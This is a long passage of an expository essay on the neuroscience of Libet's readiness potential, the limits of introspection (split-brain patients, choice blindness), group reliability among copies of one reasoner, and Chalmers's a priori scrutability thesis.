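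Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, obtained much more accurate predictions over a shorter time. They recorded 1,019 neurons while 12 epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures, performed Libet's task. Of the 760 neurons in the medial frontal lobe, which includes areas involved in planning movements, 55 had changed their firing rate one second before the patient reported deciding to move, and 128 had done so by the last 400 milliseconds. Using 256 neurons from one of these areas, the researchers could predict an approaching decision with more than 80 percent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient was aware of it.

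Most of the patients had only one key to press, so the program predicted when they would move. It had to distinguish activity shortly before a decision from activity earlier in the same trial. Because every trial ended with a key press, we can't tell from the program's accuracy how often the same neurons become active when no movement follows.

Libet's basic finding has held up. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues of almost 40 such experiments. On average, the readiness potential began 698 milliseconds before the movement, and the intention people reported came 122 milliseconds before it. Only six studies measured both, finding an average gap of 479 milliseconds, and results varied considerably across the experiments.

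### Whether people know when they decided

The clock method works only if people can notice an intention when it appears and remember the time. Triggiani and colleagues describe several experiments that cast doubt on whether they can. William Banks and Eve Isham gave people a button that they couldn't feel click, and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after each press to make the press seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. In a second experiment, people who watched their own hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than usual. In both cases the misleading information came after the decision. People seem to work out when they decided partly from when they think they moved, much as they sometimes infer their reasons for an action afterward.

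These shifts are small compared with the gap of several hundred milliseconds, so they don't reverse Libet's order of events. But they undermine the idea that people simply observe when an intention starts. Triggiani and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a reliable way to time a conscious intention.

*Probing for intentions* (2025) found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of motor preparation. This is evidence against the suggestion that people are dimly aware of preparing to move long before the moment they report, in which case the early readiness potential might not be unconscious.

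### How noise can produce a ramp

Libet's conclusion also depends on his assumption that a process begins in the brain when the averaged potential starts to rise.

A gambler's records show why this may be wrong. Suppose she bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin and goes home as soon as she is 20 dollars ahead. If we line up the records of many such evenings at the moment she leaves and average them, her winnings will climb toward 20 dollars over the last part of the evening. The climb appears because we lined up the records at a moment when she had just won, though it looks as if her luck changed at some point.

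Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the readiness potential arises in a similar way. In their model a single number, *x*, represents the level of activity that leads to movement. It starts at zero, and when it reaches a threshold the person moves. In each short interval Δ*t* it changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

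The *drift*, *I*, is a steady push toward the threshold. It represents the mild pressure to move eventually that comes from having agreed to do the task. The *leak*, *kx*, pulls the level back down, more strongly the higher the level is. The last term is *noise*, where *ξ* is a new random number at every step, as likely to be negative as positive, and *c* sets the size of the fluctuations. The term includes a square root because random steps partly cancel, so a hundred of them typically add up to only ten times the size of one.

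Schurger and colleagues set the drift *I* to 0.11, the leak rate *k* to 0.5, the noise scale *c* to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.298, with time steps of a thousandth of a second. If the level *x* is 0.2, the drift adds 0.00011 in the next step and the leak removes 0.0001, a net rise of only 0.00001. The noise typically moves *x* up or down by about 0.003.

Without noise, *x* would rise to *I*/*k*, or 0.22, where the leak balances the drift. This is below the threshold of 0.298, so the person would never move. With noise, *x* fluctuates around 0.22, typically by about 0.1, and eventually reaches the threshold. The drift and the leak make this likely to happen within several seconds, but the exact moment depends on chance.

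Schurger and colleagues ran the model many times, lined up the last few seconds before each threshold crossing, and averaged them. The average forms a ramp because the level can't jump far in a single step. Every run is at the threshold at the crossing, must have been close to it just before, and was probably still fairly high half a second earlier. The further back we look, the less the crossing restricts where the level could have been, so the average approaches the level's usual value.

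The shape is easy to calculate in a simplified case. If we let the process settle and then pick out all the moments at which *x* happens to be 0.298, its average level *s* seconds earlier is

0.22 + 0.078*e*<sup>−0.5*s*</sup>.

This gives 0.226 five seconds before the crossing, 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the crossing, so the curve gets steeper as it approaches the threshold. The actual model counts only the first crossing in each run, which makes the last part of the curve even steeper, because the level must have been below the threshold until then. The readiness potential is negative, so the curve has to be turned upside down for comparison, and it then looks much like the one that Kornhuber and Deecke discovered.

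No event in the individual runs corresponds to the start of this ramp. Two seconds before a crossing, the drift, leak and noise are the same as at any other time, and the level could just as well have fallen again.

Libet and colleagues had considered a similar possibility in 1983, that random activity might have to reach a threshold before a person moves and might do so at about the time of awareness. But they argued that something would still have to bias the random activity when the readiness potential begins, so the brain would still start the process first. This argument is mistaken, because in the model the average can rise without any such bias.

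### Evidence for the model

To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people perform Libet's task. They chose the values for drift, leak and threshold that best matched how long people waited before moving. With those values, the model also closely reproduced the average readiness potential of the 14 people who showed one, until 150 milliseconds before they pressed the button.

The researchers then interrupted the task with clicks at unpredictable moments, and people had to press the button as fast as they could after each one. If the activity is always fluctuating, it will sometimes be near the threshold by chance when the click comes, and the person should then react faster. As predicted, the fastest third of responses followed a more negative potential than the slowest third, and the difference was present during the half second before the click. People couldn't have been preparing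 for the click because they didn't know when it would come, and the researchers excluded the 4 percent of trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

Schurger and colleagues suggest using the word "decision" for the moment when brain activity crosses the threshold, which they place about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People in their experiment reported the urge to move at almost exactly that time. On this account, awareness does not lag behind the decision, and Libet found a gap because he mistook the early part of the ramp for a decision. The model may also explain why engineers have had trouble using the readiness potential to detect intentions as they arise. If the activity often approaches the threshold and falls back, a device triggered by a rise will give many false alarms.

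Schurger and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that the readiness potential *could* reflect random fluctuations. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues studied people waiting for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks, participants could choose to skip ahead, and in others they skipped when instructed to. Before the skips they chose themselves, their brain signals became more alike from one trial to the next, which suggests consistent preparation rather than random fluctuations alone.

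The strongest criticism comes from *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023), co-written by John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the two-button experiment. It points out that nobody has measured the random fluctuations directly; they are part of the model, and researchers infer them from averages. People also tend to overlook the drift. By the time the model reaches the threshold, the drift has contributed 0.7 on average, while the noise averages out to zero. The noise explains why some trials take longer than others, but most of the push toward movement is steady. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger used a later version of the model with more realistic noise that is correlated over time. With the values in that version, the drift alone would carry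 the level past the threshold.

A model with no noise during the trial can explain the same data. In a *ballistic accumulator*, chance sets the starting level and the speed of the rise at the beginning of each trial, and the level then rises at that constant speed. This model also produces a realistic readiness potential and predicts faster responses to clicks when the level is already high. But the starting level and speed determine the time of the movement as soon as the trial begins, many seconds before the person is aware of deciding.

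The available recordings don't determine whether the decision comes early or late, and in 2025 *Probing for intentions* still described the significance of the readiness potential as contested. This uncertainty does not restore Libet's interpretation. In Schurger's model the outcome remains open until the threshold, while in the ballistic model it is fixed from the start. Neither model places the decision where the averaged potential begins to rise, which is what Libet measured.

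### From timing to free will

Libet (1999) wrote that on the traditional view of free will, one would expect the conscious will to appear before the readiness potential or at its onset. Haggard and Libet wrote more bluntly in a joint article that if the intention came after the onset, "then conscious free will cannot exist", because a conscious state would be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause. The full argument that nobody has free will needs several premises.

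1. The readiness potential begins before people are aware of intending to move.
2. When it begins, the brain has already decided to move.
3. An act is free only if a conscious decision starts it.
4. So the movements in Libet's experiment were not free.
5. All human choices are like those movements in this respect.
6. So no human choices are free.

Only the claim about timing (1) comes directly from the recordings.

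The philosopher Alfred Mele rejects the claim that a decision has occurred when the potential begins (2), for a reason that doesn't depend on the accumulator model. Mele, who co-wrote the review by Triggiani and colleagues, distinguishes wanting to do something from intending to do it. Someone may want to go to a party in San Diego and also to one in San Francisco on the same evening, but she doesn't intend to go to either until she makes up her mind. Libet told his students to report an "urge", a "wanting", an "intention" or a "decision", as if these were the same. Early brain activity might help produce an urge, while the intention to move comes later. The students who suppressed some of their urges evidently had those urges without moving.

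Compatibilists reject the requirement that free acts begin with a conscious decision (3). Hume required only that people act as they choose, and many later compatibilists ask whether a person can recognize reasons and act on them. Drivers often signal a turn without consciously intending to, yet they do it voluntarily and are responsible if they forget. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008), a response to the experiment with two buttons, suggests that whether "we" choose freely depends on whether "we" are our conscious minds or whole people, including our brains. If the frontopolar cortex is part of the person who chooses, its activity does not threaten her freedom.

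Haggard and Libet's reasoning also contains a false choice, because a conscious intention could be both a consequence of brain activity and a cause of the movement, just as a domino in the middle of a row is knocked over by one domino and knocks over the next. Anyone who thinks that mental states depend on the brain should expect a conscious intention to have earlier causes there. The timing is equally compatible with earlier activity producing both the movement and the feeling of intending it, while the feeling itself does nothing. This would trouble many compatibilists if it were true of deliberation generally, because the reasons people consciously consider would then never affect what they do. Knowing which event came first isn't enough to find out whether conscious intentions affect behavior. One would have to change people's intentions and see whether their behavior changed.

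The students had also consciously agreed, well before any readiness potential, to flex their wrists at some point during each trial. In Schurger's model, the drift represents the effect of that agreement, so a conscious decision contributes to every movement even though it doesn't fix the moment. But unconscious activity may precede such decisions too. In an experiment by Triggiani and colleagues, 22 people formed an intention to press a key, waited about two and a half seconds and then pressed it. A brain signal preceded the reported time of the intention by about 380 milliseconds. Libet's kind of result therefore also occurs with plans made in advance, though one still needs the premise about conscious beginnings to conclude that they aren't free.

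The claim that all choices resemble wrist movements (5) is probably the weakest. The researchers asked people to move for no reason at no particular time, whereas debates about free will are usually about choices such as whether to marry or report a crime. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice by showing people pairs of charities and asking them to press a button for one. In some trials the choice could determine which charity received a $1,000 donation, and in others both would receive the same amount either way. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered.

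An accumulator model could explain this, because a strong preference for one charity would drive the decision and random fluctuations would matter much less. The experiment makes it risky to draw conclusions about important decisions from the readiness potentials of people flexing their wrists. It doesn't establish that consciousness starts important decisions, because other unconscious activity could precede them without appearing as a readiness potential.

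### What the experiments changed

Libet's 1983 experiment made it hard to believe that nothing relevant happens in the brain until a person feels the urge to move. Introspection would not have revealed this earlier activity, since Libet's students said that their urges came "out of nowhere". Spinoza would have predicted such reports from people who don't know the causes of their acts, but he could not have known that some of those causes are detectable half a second in advance, or that a program could predict, slightly better than chance, which button someone would press.

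Even someone who believes that the mind is separate from the brain can accept these findings. Schurger and colleagues mention that the philosopher Karl Popper and the neuroscientist John Eccles had earlier suggested a role for spontaneous brain activity in voluntary movement. Scientists ignored the idea because it was part of a theory that separated the mind from the brain. The experiments also don't test determinism. A prediction can be right 60 percent of the time whether or not earlier events fully cause the choice. The noise in the accumulator model may be truly random, or may result from deterministic processes too complicated to follow.

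The dispute over the readiness potential also shows that more thought can correct the interpretation of an experiment. Libet's inference had a mathematical flaw that anyone with his paper and some knowledge of random processes could have found in 1983, without new recordings. He and his colleagues came close when they discussed a random process with a threshold. But a mathematician could have shown only that fluctuations might produce the ramp. The experiment with the clicks was needed to provide evidence that the activity wanders when nobody is about to move, and further recordings will be needed to decide between Schurger's model and the ballistic one.

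## What introspection gets wrong about one's own reasons

Anyone who thinks a question through relies on memory for the evidence and on introspection to tell which reasons are persuasive. Faults in either are difficult to catch by thinking harder, because checking uses the same memory and introspection. Libet's students may have been wrong by a fraction of a second about when they decided to move. Other experiments suggest that people can be wrong about why they chose something, and even about what they chose.

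### Patients with divided brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing patients who had had this operation. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mostly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech.

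*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the results from split-brain patients. A patient could name an object that appeared on the right. When the object appeared on the left, the patient said nothing had been there, yet could pick out the correct object with the left hand. After the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why.

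In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. He explained, as if it were obvious, that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The researchers had good reason to think that he chose the shovel because of the snow, since they had controlled what each hemisphere received.

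The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked in 1971 how many minds a split-brain patient has. It would be strange for one mind to recognize an object and sincerely deny having seen it, but if there are two minds, it is strange that patients behave so normally outside the laboratory. Nagel also found it implausible that a second mind exists only during the experiments. He concluded that these patients may have no whole number of minds. He suspected that the ordinary idea of a single mind is questionable even for healthy people, because the unity of their minds also depends on how well parts of the brain exchange information.

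In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined being able to divide his mind during a physics exam, so that each hand could work on a different calculation. He would have two streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other. The experiences within each stream would be united, but not by belonging to Parfit, because the experiences in the other stream would belong to him too. He concluded that we can explain the unity of a mind without a separate self that has all its experiences. A critic could reply that there are briefly two people in the exam, though it would be odd if one of them ceased to exist when the streams rejoined. Parfit's case is imaginary, but split-brain patients gave him reason to think something like it could happen.

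Later experiments made split-brain patients' minds look less divided. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues found that patients could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, using either hand or speech. One patient was better at matching pictures to each other on the left side of view and pictures to words on the right, whether he answered with either hand or aloud. This suggested that perception was divided but control of the response was not. Patients who had earlier said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify what had appeared.

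Pinto's results could mean that one mind receives information it can't fully combine, or that two minds coordinate what they do, perhaps by picking up slight movements of the eyes or face. De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, agree that there isn't enough evidence to decide. A more recent paper, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describes a patient whose surgeon had left a small part of the corpus callosum intact. He performed like someone whose brain had never been divided, so even a narrow connection between the hemispheres can be enough for normal performance.

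Whichever interpretation is correct, the patients' own impressions are a poor guide to what has changed. They generally report feeling the same as before the operation. In the experiments in *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient could still deliberately compare visual information from the two sides but no longer combined it automatically, and was unaware that anything was missing.

### Stockings and detergent

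People with intact brains also give mistaken explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby in a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they decide. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

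In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named examples of various things. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

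Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people don't observe the causes of their judgments and instead report whatever cause seems plausible. They gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving students found the excerpt. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it made much the same prediction about its effect, so those who had read it seem to have learned nothing from the experience about what caused their reaction.

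These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They admit, however, that they were no better at predicting what would influence participants than the participants were at reporting it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision process, not part of it, so introspection shouldn't be expected to reveal it. That may be a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know whether to trust her choice, since she needs to know about the causes too.

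### Defending a choice one didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

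People noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they said afterward they had suspected, the figure was at most 26 percent. People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as choices they had. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have noticed such a swap.

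*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a similar trick with moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, either general principles or current issues in Sweden, on a scale from 1 to 9. When a participant turned back to the first page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to explain three of their answers, including two to reversed statements.

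Participants noticed about 47 percent of the reversals, counting both those they corrected and those they said afterward had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally against their original view at least once, as judged by three raters who didn't know what that view was. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given a strong answer, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at either end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no more likely to notice than the others.

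Other researchers have repeated the basic result, but with very different detection rates. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5 percent of changes to their ratings. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61 percent of changes to their questionnaire answers, though 72 percent of participants missed at least one of three changes.

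Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swaps but don't mention them. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed the wrong picture after 8 of 30 choices. People mentioned 56 percent of the swaps during the task. Afterward, when they looked at all 30 pairs, they identified 84 percent of the swaps and wrongly picked about 3 percent of the other pairs. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong pictures. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

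The low figures in the earlier experiments therefore probably underestimate how much people noticed. But when Grassi and colleagues used faces, their 23 participants neither mentioned nor later identified about a quarter of the swaps. The researchers also didn't test moral opinions. People in the park could easily have said that they had misread a statement, and many did. Some of the others may have suspected a mistake and kept quiet, but arguing for the opposite view seems like more effort than correcting a form.

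### How well people know their reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do understand their own choices. It reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or movies to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. The researchers calculated from the choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then compared this with the weights the person reported.

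The average correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and were paid for estimating that person's weights accurately, but they did worse than the people who made the choices. This suggests that the choosers weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behavior.

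These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. The attributes of the homes were on the screen and obviously relevant, whereas nobody thinks that being on the far right is a reason to prefer a pair of stockings. It seems people can often tell which of the considerations they recognize as reasons mattered most, but not whether something else influenced them. A careful thinker has more cause to worry about the influences she doesn't recognize, because she won't try to correct for them.

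People also can't easily tell how good their introspection is. Accuracy in the studies of homes and movies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict it. Experts couldn't predict how reliable such reports would be either. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, the average prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher.

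### What people could find out without a laboratory

Philosophers suspected long ago that people misunderstand their own motives. In his *Maxims* (1665), François de La Rochefoucauld traced many apparent virtues to self-love. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that even the most strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers our secret motives. But both were mainly concerned with errors that flatter us. They would have had no particular reason to expect errors about why someone chose a pair of stockings. Nisbett and Wilson studied such trivial decisions partly because nobody's pride is at stake in them.

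People may make the same error when they only imagine being in a situation. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present. The participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them. Latané and Darley also described the experiments to a new group, who predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

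Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that some failures of introspection are failures of attention. In one experiment, many people who were busy with another task didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene, though they could easily see the gorilla if they looked for it. If people overlook their own mental processes for the same reason, they could learn to notice them, as many therapists and meditation teachers assume. Morris finds plenty of indirect evidence for this but very little direct evidence. If he is right, people could correct some of their errors by practicing on their own, but they would still need a way to tell whether practice had made their reports more accurate or only more detailed.

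In each of these experiments, the researchers had a record that didn't depend on the participant's memory, such as which photograph someone had chosen or which side of the brain had received a picture. Finding out how often people's reports are wrong, and in which situations, requires comparing the reports with a record of this kind. The record can also come from outside a laboratory. A diary would show a woman that she had changed her mind about surveillance, and a store's sales records might show that customers prefer whatever is on the right.

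### When every deliberator is the same person

A group can often correct its members' mistakes. According to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each person has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority of three people will be right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 people about 98 percent. But if each person has only a 40 percent chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2 percent of the time.

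Independence among voters matters as much as competence. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, gives the example of 100 voters, 99 of whom believe something only because the other one does. Their unanimous vote is no better than one person's opinion. The copies of one person in HCH have the same memories and habits of thought, so they could give the same answer even if none of them follows another. If copies who receive the same question always answer alike, a million of them are no more reliable than one. If their answers vary a little, a majority vote can correct careless mistakes, but not a mistake that most of them tend to make.

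Smith doubts that even real philosophers, who differ from one another, are reliable enough for their agreement to be evidence of truth. People tend to favor evidence that supports what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. Smith also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that most of his peers at Oxford believed in a sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of his generation who had studied at Harvard did not.

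More direct evidence of bias among philosophers comes from experiments that Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published in 2012 and 2015. The order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their judgments about as much as it influenced other people's. A philosopher who reads the dilemmas only once has no way to notice this influence.

When philosophers start from different views, each one's bias toward their own view tends to keep the disagreement going, and each side has a motive to look for flaws in the other's arguments. Copies of one person all start from the same view, so the same bias would lead them to agree, and they might take their agreement as a sign that they had settled the question.

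The copies could still find some of their shared faults without outside help. If some read the dilemmas in one order and some in the other, a difference in their answers would reveal the influence of order on them and on the person they were copied from. But someone has to think of varying the order, and the method works only for influences that can differ between copies. If they all put family before strangers because of how they grew up, they will do so whatever the wording of the question. Someone with a different upbringing might object, which would give the copies a reason to look for the cause. They may remember people who disagreed with them, but they can't ask those people anything new.

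## Whether every possible finding could be reasoned through in advance

People who cannot run an experiment can still say what they would conclude from each possible result. Ignatowsky's derivation gave a conditional answer of this kind, since it covers every value of the constant *n*. The claim that moral beliefs lack justification *if* people would hold them whether or not they were true is also conditional. If a group could work out such answers for every possible finding, closed deliberation would lose very little, because the group would need observation only to learn which answer applied.

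### What an ideal reasoner could work out

Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing the World*, defends a thesis on which such a book is possible in principle. He starts with the intellect that Laplace imagined, which knows the state of every particle but would still have gaps in its knowledge. If physics is indeterministic, the present doesn't fix the future. An intellect that had never seen colors might not know what it is like to see red, and no physical description would tell it that today is Tuesday. Chalmers therefore gives it more to start with:

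- the truths of physics, for all of space and time;
- truths about what conscious experiences are like;
- a few truths about who and when the reasoner is;
- a statement that nothing has been left out.

Chalmers also makes the question conditional by asking what follows *if* the basic truths hold. This avoids the paradoxes of an intellect inside the universe, which would need a mind as complex as the whole universe and could predict its own actions and then do something else. His thesis, *A Priori Scrutability*, is that there is a limited class of basic truths from which an ideal reasoner could work out every other truth in this conditional way, without further observation. The class may use only a few families of concepts. Fewer than about ten would be ideal and twenty would be acceptable, but more than a hundred would be "pushing things". The thesis also rules out tricks such as encoding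 every truth in one enormous number.

To make the thesis plausible, Chalmers imagines a *Cosmoscope*, a device that stores the basic truths and lets its user zoom in on any place and time or share anyone's experiences. Donaldson's (2014) review of the book, also titled *Constructing the World*, explains the argument. A reasonably intelligent user could find out who Jack the Ripper was. The device only presents the basic truths in a convenient form, so a good enough reasoner could get the same answer from the truths themselves.

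People can do this without defining the words in the answer. In an example from the philosopher Edmund Gettier, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has just sold his Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it. They can tell this from the description, although nobody has found a definition of knowledge without counterexamples. If people can judge unfamiliar cases of freedom or justice equally well, they can fill in many pages of the book by reasoning alone. Chalmers concludes that any failure of philosophical knowledge comes either from ignorance of the basic truths or from imperfect reasoning.

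### Moving the evidence into the "if"

A user of the Cosmoscope might recognize water partly because of what she learned at school, in which case her conditional knowledge would depend on earlier observations. Chalmers uses front-loading to argue that this dependence is never essential.

Donaldson illustrates the idea with Aurel, who has never been to Australia but knows from maps, pictures and other people that Sydney has an opera house. Aurel could suspend his belief in all this evidence, *E*, then suppose *E* and conclude that there is an opera house. When he dropped the supposition, he would be left with the conditional "if *E*, then Sydney has an opera house". He only supposed *E*, so his knowledge of the conditional doesn't rest on it. Since *E* was all the evidence he had, he knows the conditional a priori. Yet the conditional isn't true by definition, because Aurel could have all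 this evidence and still be the victim of an elaborate practical joke.

The argument for the general thesis has the same form. Let *M* be any truth, such as the truth that water is H₂O.

1. An ideal reasoner can know that if the basic truths hold, then *M*, perhaps by relying on background evidence.
2. The reasoner could rely on *core evidence* alone, which consists of introspection and the perception of simple qualities such as shape and color.
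3. By front-loading, the reasoner can know a priori that if the basic truths and the core evidence hold, then *M*.
4. The basic truths already imply everything in the core evidence.
5. So the reasoner can know a priori that if the basic truths hold, then *M*.

"Can" here means "can in principle", whatever the practical limits. As Donaldson points out, a sentence may count as a priori for someone even if its only proof is infinitely long. Howell (2015) describes the same standard in mathematics. If a deduction were too complicated for any naturally evolved creature, a mathematician might stop looking for it, but she wouldn't conclude that the theorem doesn't follow from the axioms. The thesis is therefore about what the basic truths imply, not how much of that any actual group could find.

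### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Heck (2018), in *The Frontloading Argument*, accepts Aurel's reasoning but objects to the step about core evidence. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued that nobody can get from the basic truths to "water is H₂O" without also relying on background knowledge that the world is simple. Front-loading turns this into "if the basic truths hold and the world is simple, then water is H₂O", which Block and Stalnaker could accept. To remove the clause about simplicity, Chalmers needs core evidence to be enough without any background knowledge. Heck shows that this premise would establish A Priori Scrutability without any front-loading, so nobody who doubts the thesis will grant it.

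Perhaps people merely tend to reason as if the world were simple, without believing that it is. Chalmers replies that someone could always replace this tendency with an explicit belief and then move that belief into the "if". Heck answers that this adds another clause, and that removing that clause requires the same disputed premise. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because two background facts might each be knowable only with the help of the other. Front-loading then gives two conditionals, that the first fact holds if the second does and vice versa. Both can be true when neither fact holds.

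This objection is more serious for Chalmers than for closed deliberation. People who stop making observations still have what they learned before, so they only need to know the conditionals, whether or not they know them a priori. They can also put any assumption into the "if", provided they notice they are making it. Heck cites evidence that children expect the world to contain natural kinds from so early an age that the expectation may be innate. Physicists in 1850 had a similar habit of adding speeds together. They could have worked out hundreds of conditionals about light from moving lamps without ever including "if speeds add".

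Ethics is a harder case for front-loading because the background assumptions may be moral. In the lobster argument, the group would have to add to the "if" the premise that causing avoidable pain is wrong. A cook who rejects that premise can still accept the whole conditional, so the disagreement over the premise remains unresolved.

### What philosophers bring to the armchair

Nolan (2014), in *The A Posteriori Armchair*, argues that philosophers rely on experience even though most of them rarely visit a laboratory. Someone who asks whether a clay statue is the same thing as the clay needs to know that one can squash a statue without destroying the clay. Nolan thinks he learned this from playing with play dough. As far as he knows, no political philosopher in the English-speaking world defends feudal aristocracy, and one reason is surely that they know how it worked out. Even the preference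 for simple theories draws on the record of which theories have succeeded.

Nolan describes how philosophers actually know things and leaves open whether an ideal being could know the same things a priori, so his argument is compatible with Chalmers's thesis. But he doubts that people can always evaluate evidence by supposing it, as Aurel does. A small child who touches a hotplate learns that it is dangerous, but she probably could not have worked out beforehand that such an experience would be a good reason to think so. Chalmers can answer that an ideal reasoner could have, which protects his thesis but doesn't show that the child could.

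Closed deliberation allows people to draw on earlier experience. The problem is that their standards of reasoning came from experience too. Nolan counts the discovery of how to construct good theories among the most important results of the scientific revolution, and he thinks people made it along with their discoveries about the physical world. A group that began closed deliberation in 1500 would have missed the facts about planets and falling bodies, and would also have had fewer successes and failures to learn from when judging what makes a good explanation.

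### Whether an observation can change the question

Front-loading depends on a sharp division between beliefs that depend on evidence and beliefs that depend only on concepts. W. V. Quine rejected this division in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that observations test our beliefs together rather than one at a time. We can keep any belief if we change enough others, and "no statement is immune to revision", including the laws of logic. If he is right, we might revise even a conditional worked out in advance when the evidence arrives.

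Chalmers replies with an example in *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a lecture handout. Fred says that all bachelors are tidy. He then meets an untidy unmarried man of 25 and insists that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. To tell whether Fred has changed the meaning of "bachelor", we can ask what he would have said earlier if asked to suppose that such a man existed. If he would have given the same answer, he always used the word oddly; otherwise, he has changed its meaning or is being irrational.

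One can state the test in terms of probability. When a rational person learns *E* and nothing else, her new confidence in a statement *S* should equal the confidence she previously had in *S* on the supposition that *E* is true:

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*S*) = *p*<sub>old</sub>(*S* | *E*).

If the two differ and she has reasoned well, the meaning of *S* must have changed. So Quine is right that people can give up any sentence, but sometimes they give it up only by using its words in a new way.

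The handout lists "huge idealization" among the remaining problems. It also mentions the objections that people may not have a definite confidence for every supposition and might sometimes have good reason to reset the confidence they started with. *Quinean Updates*, a later defense of Quine, argues that Chalmers's criticisms fail once one understands Quine's two claims properly.

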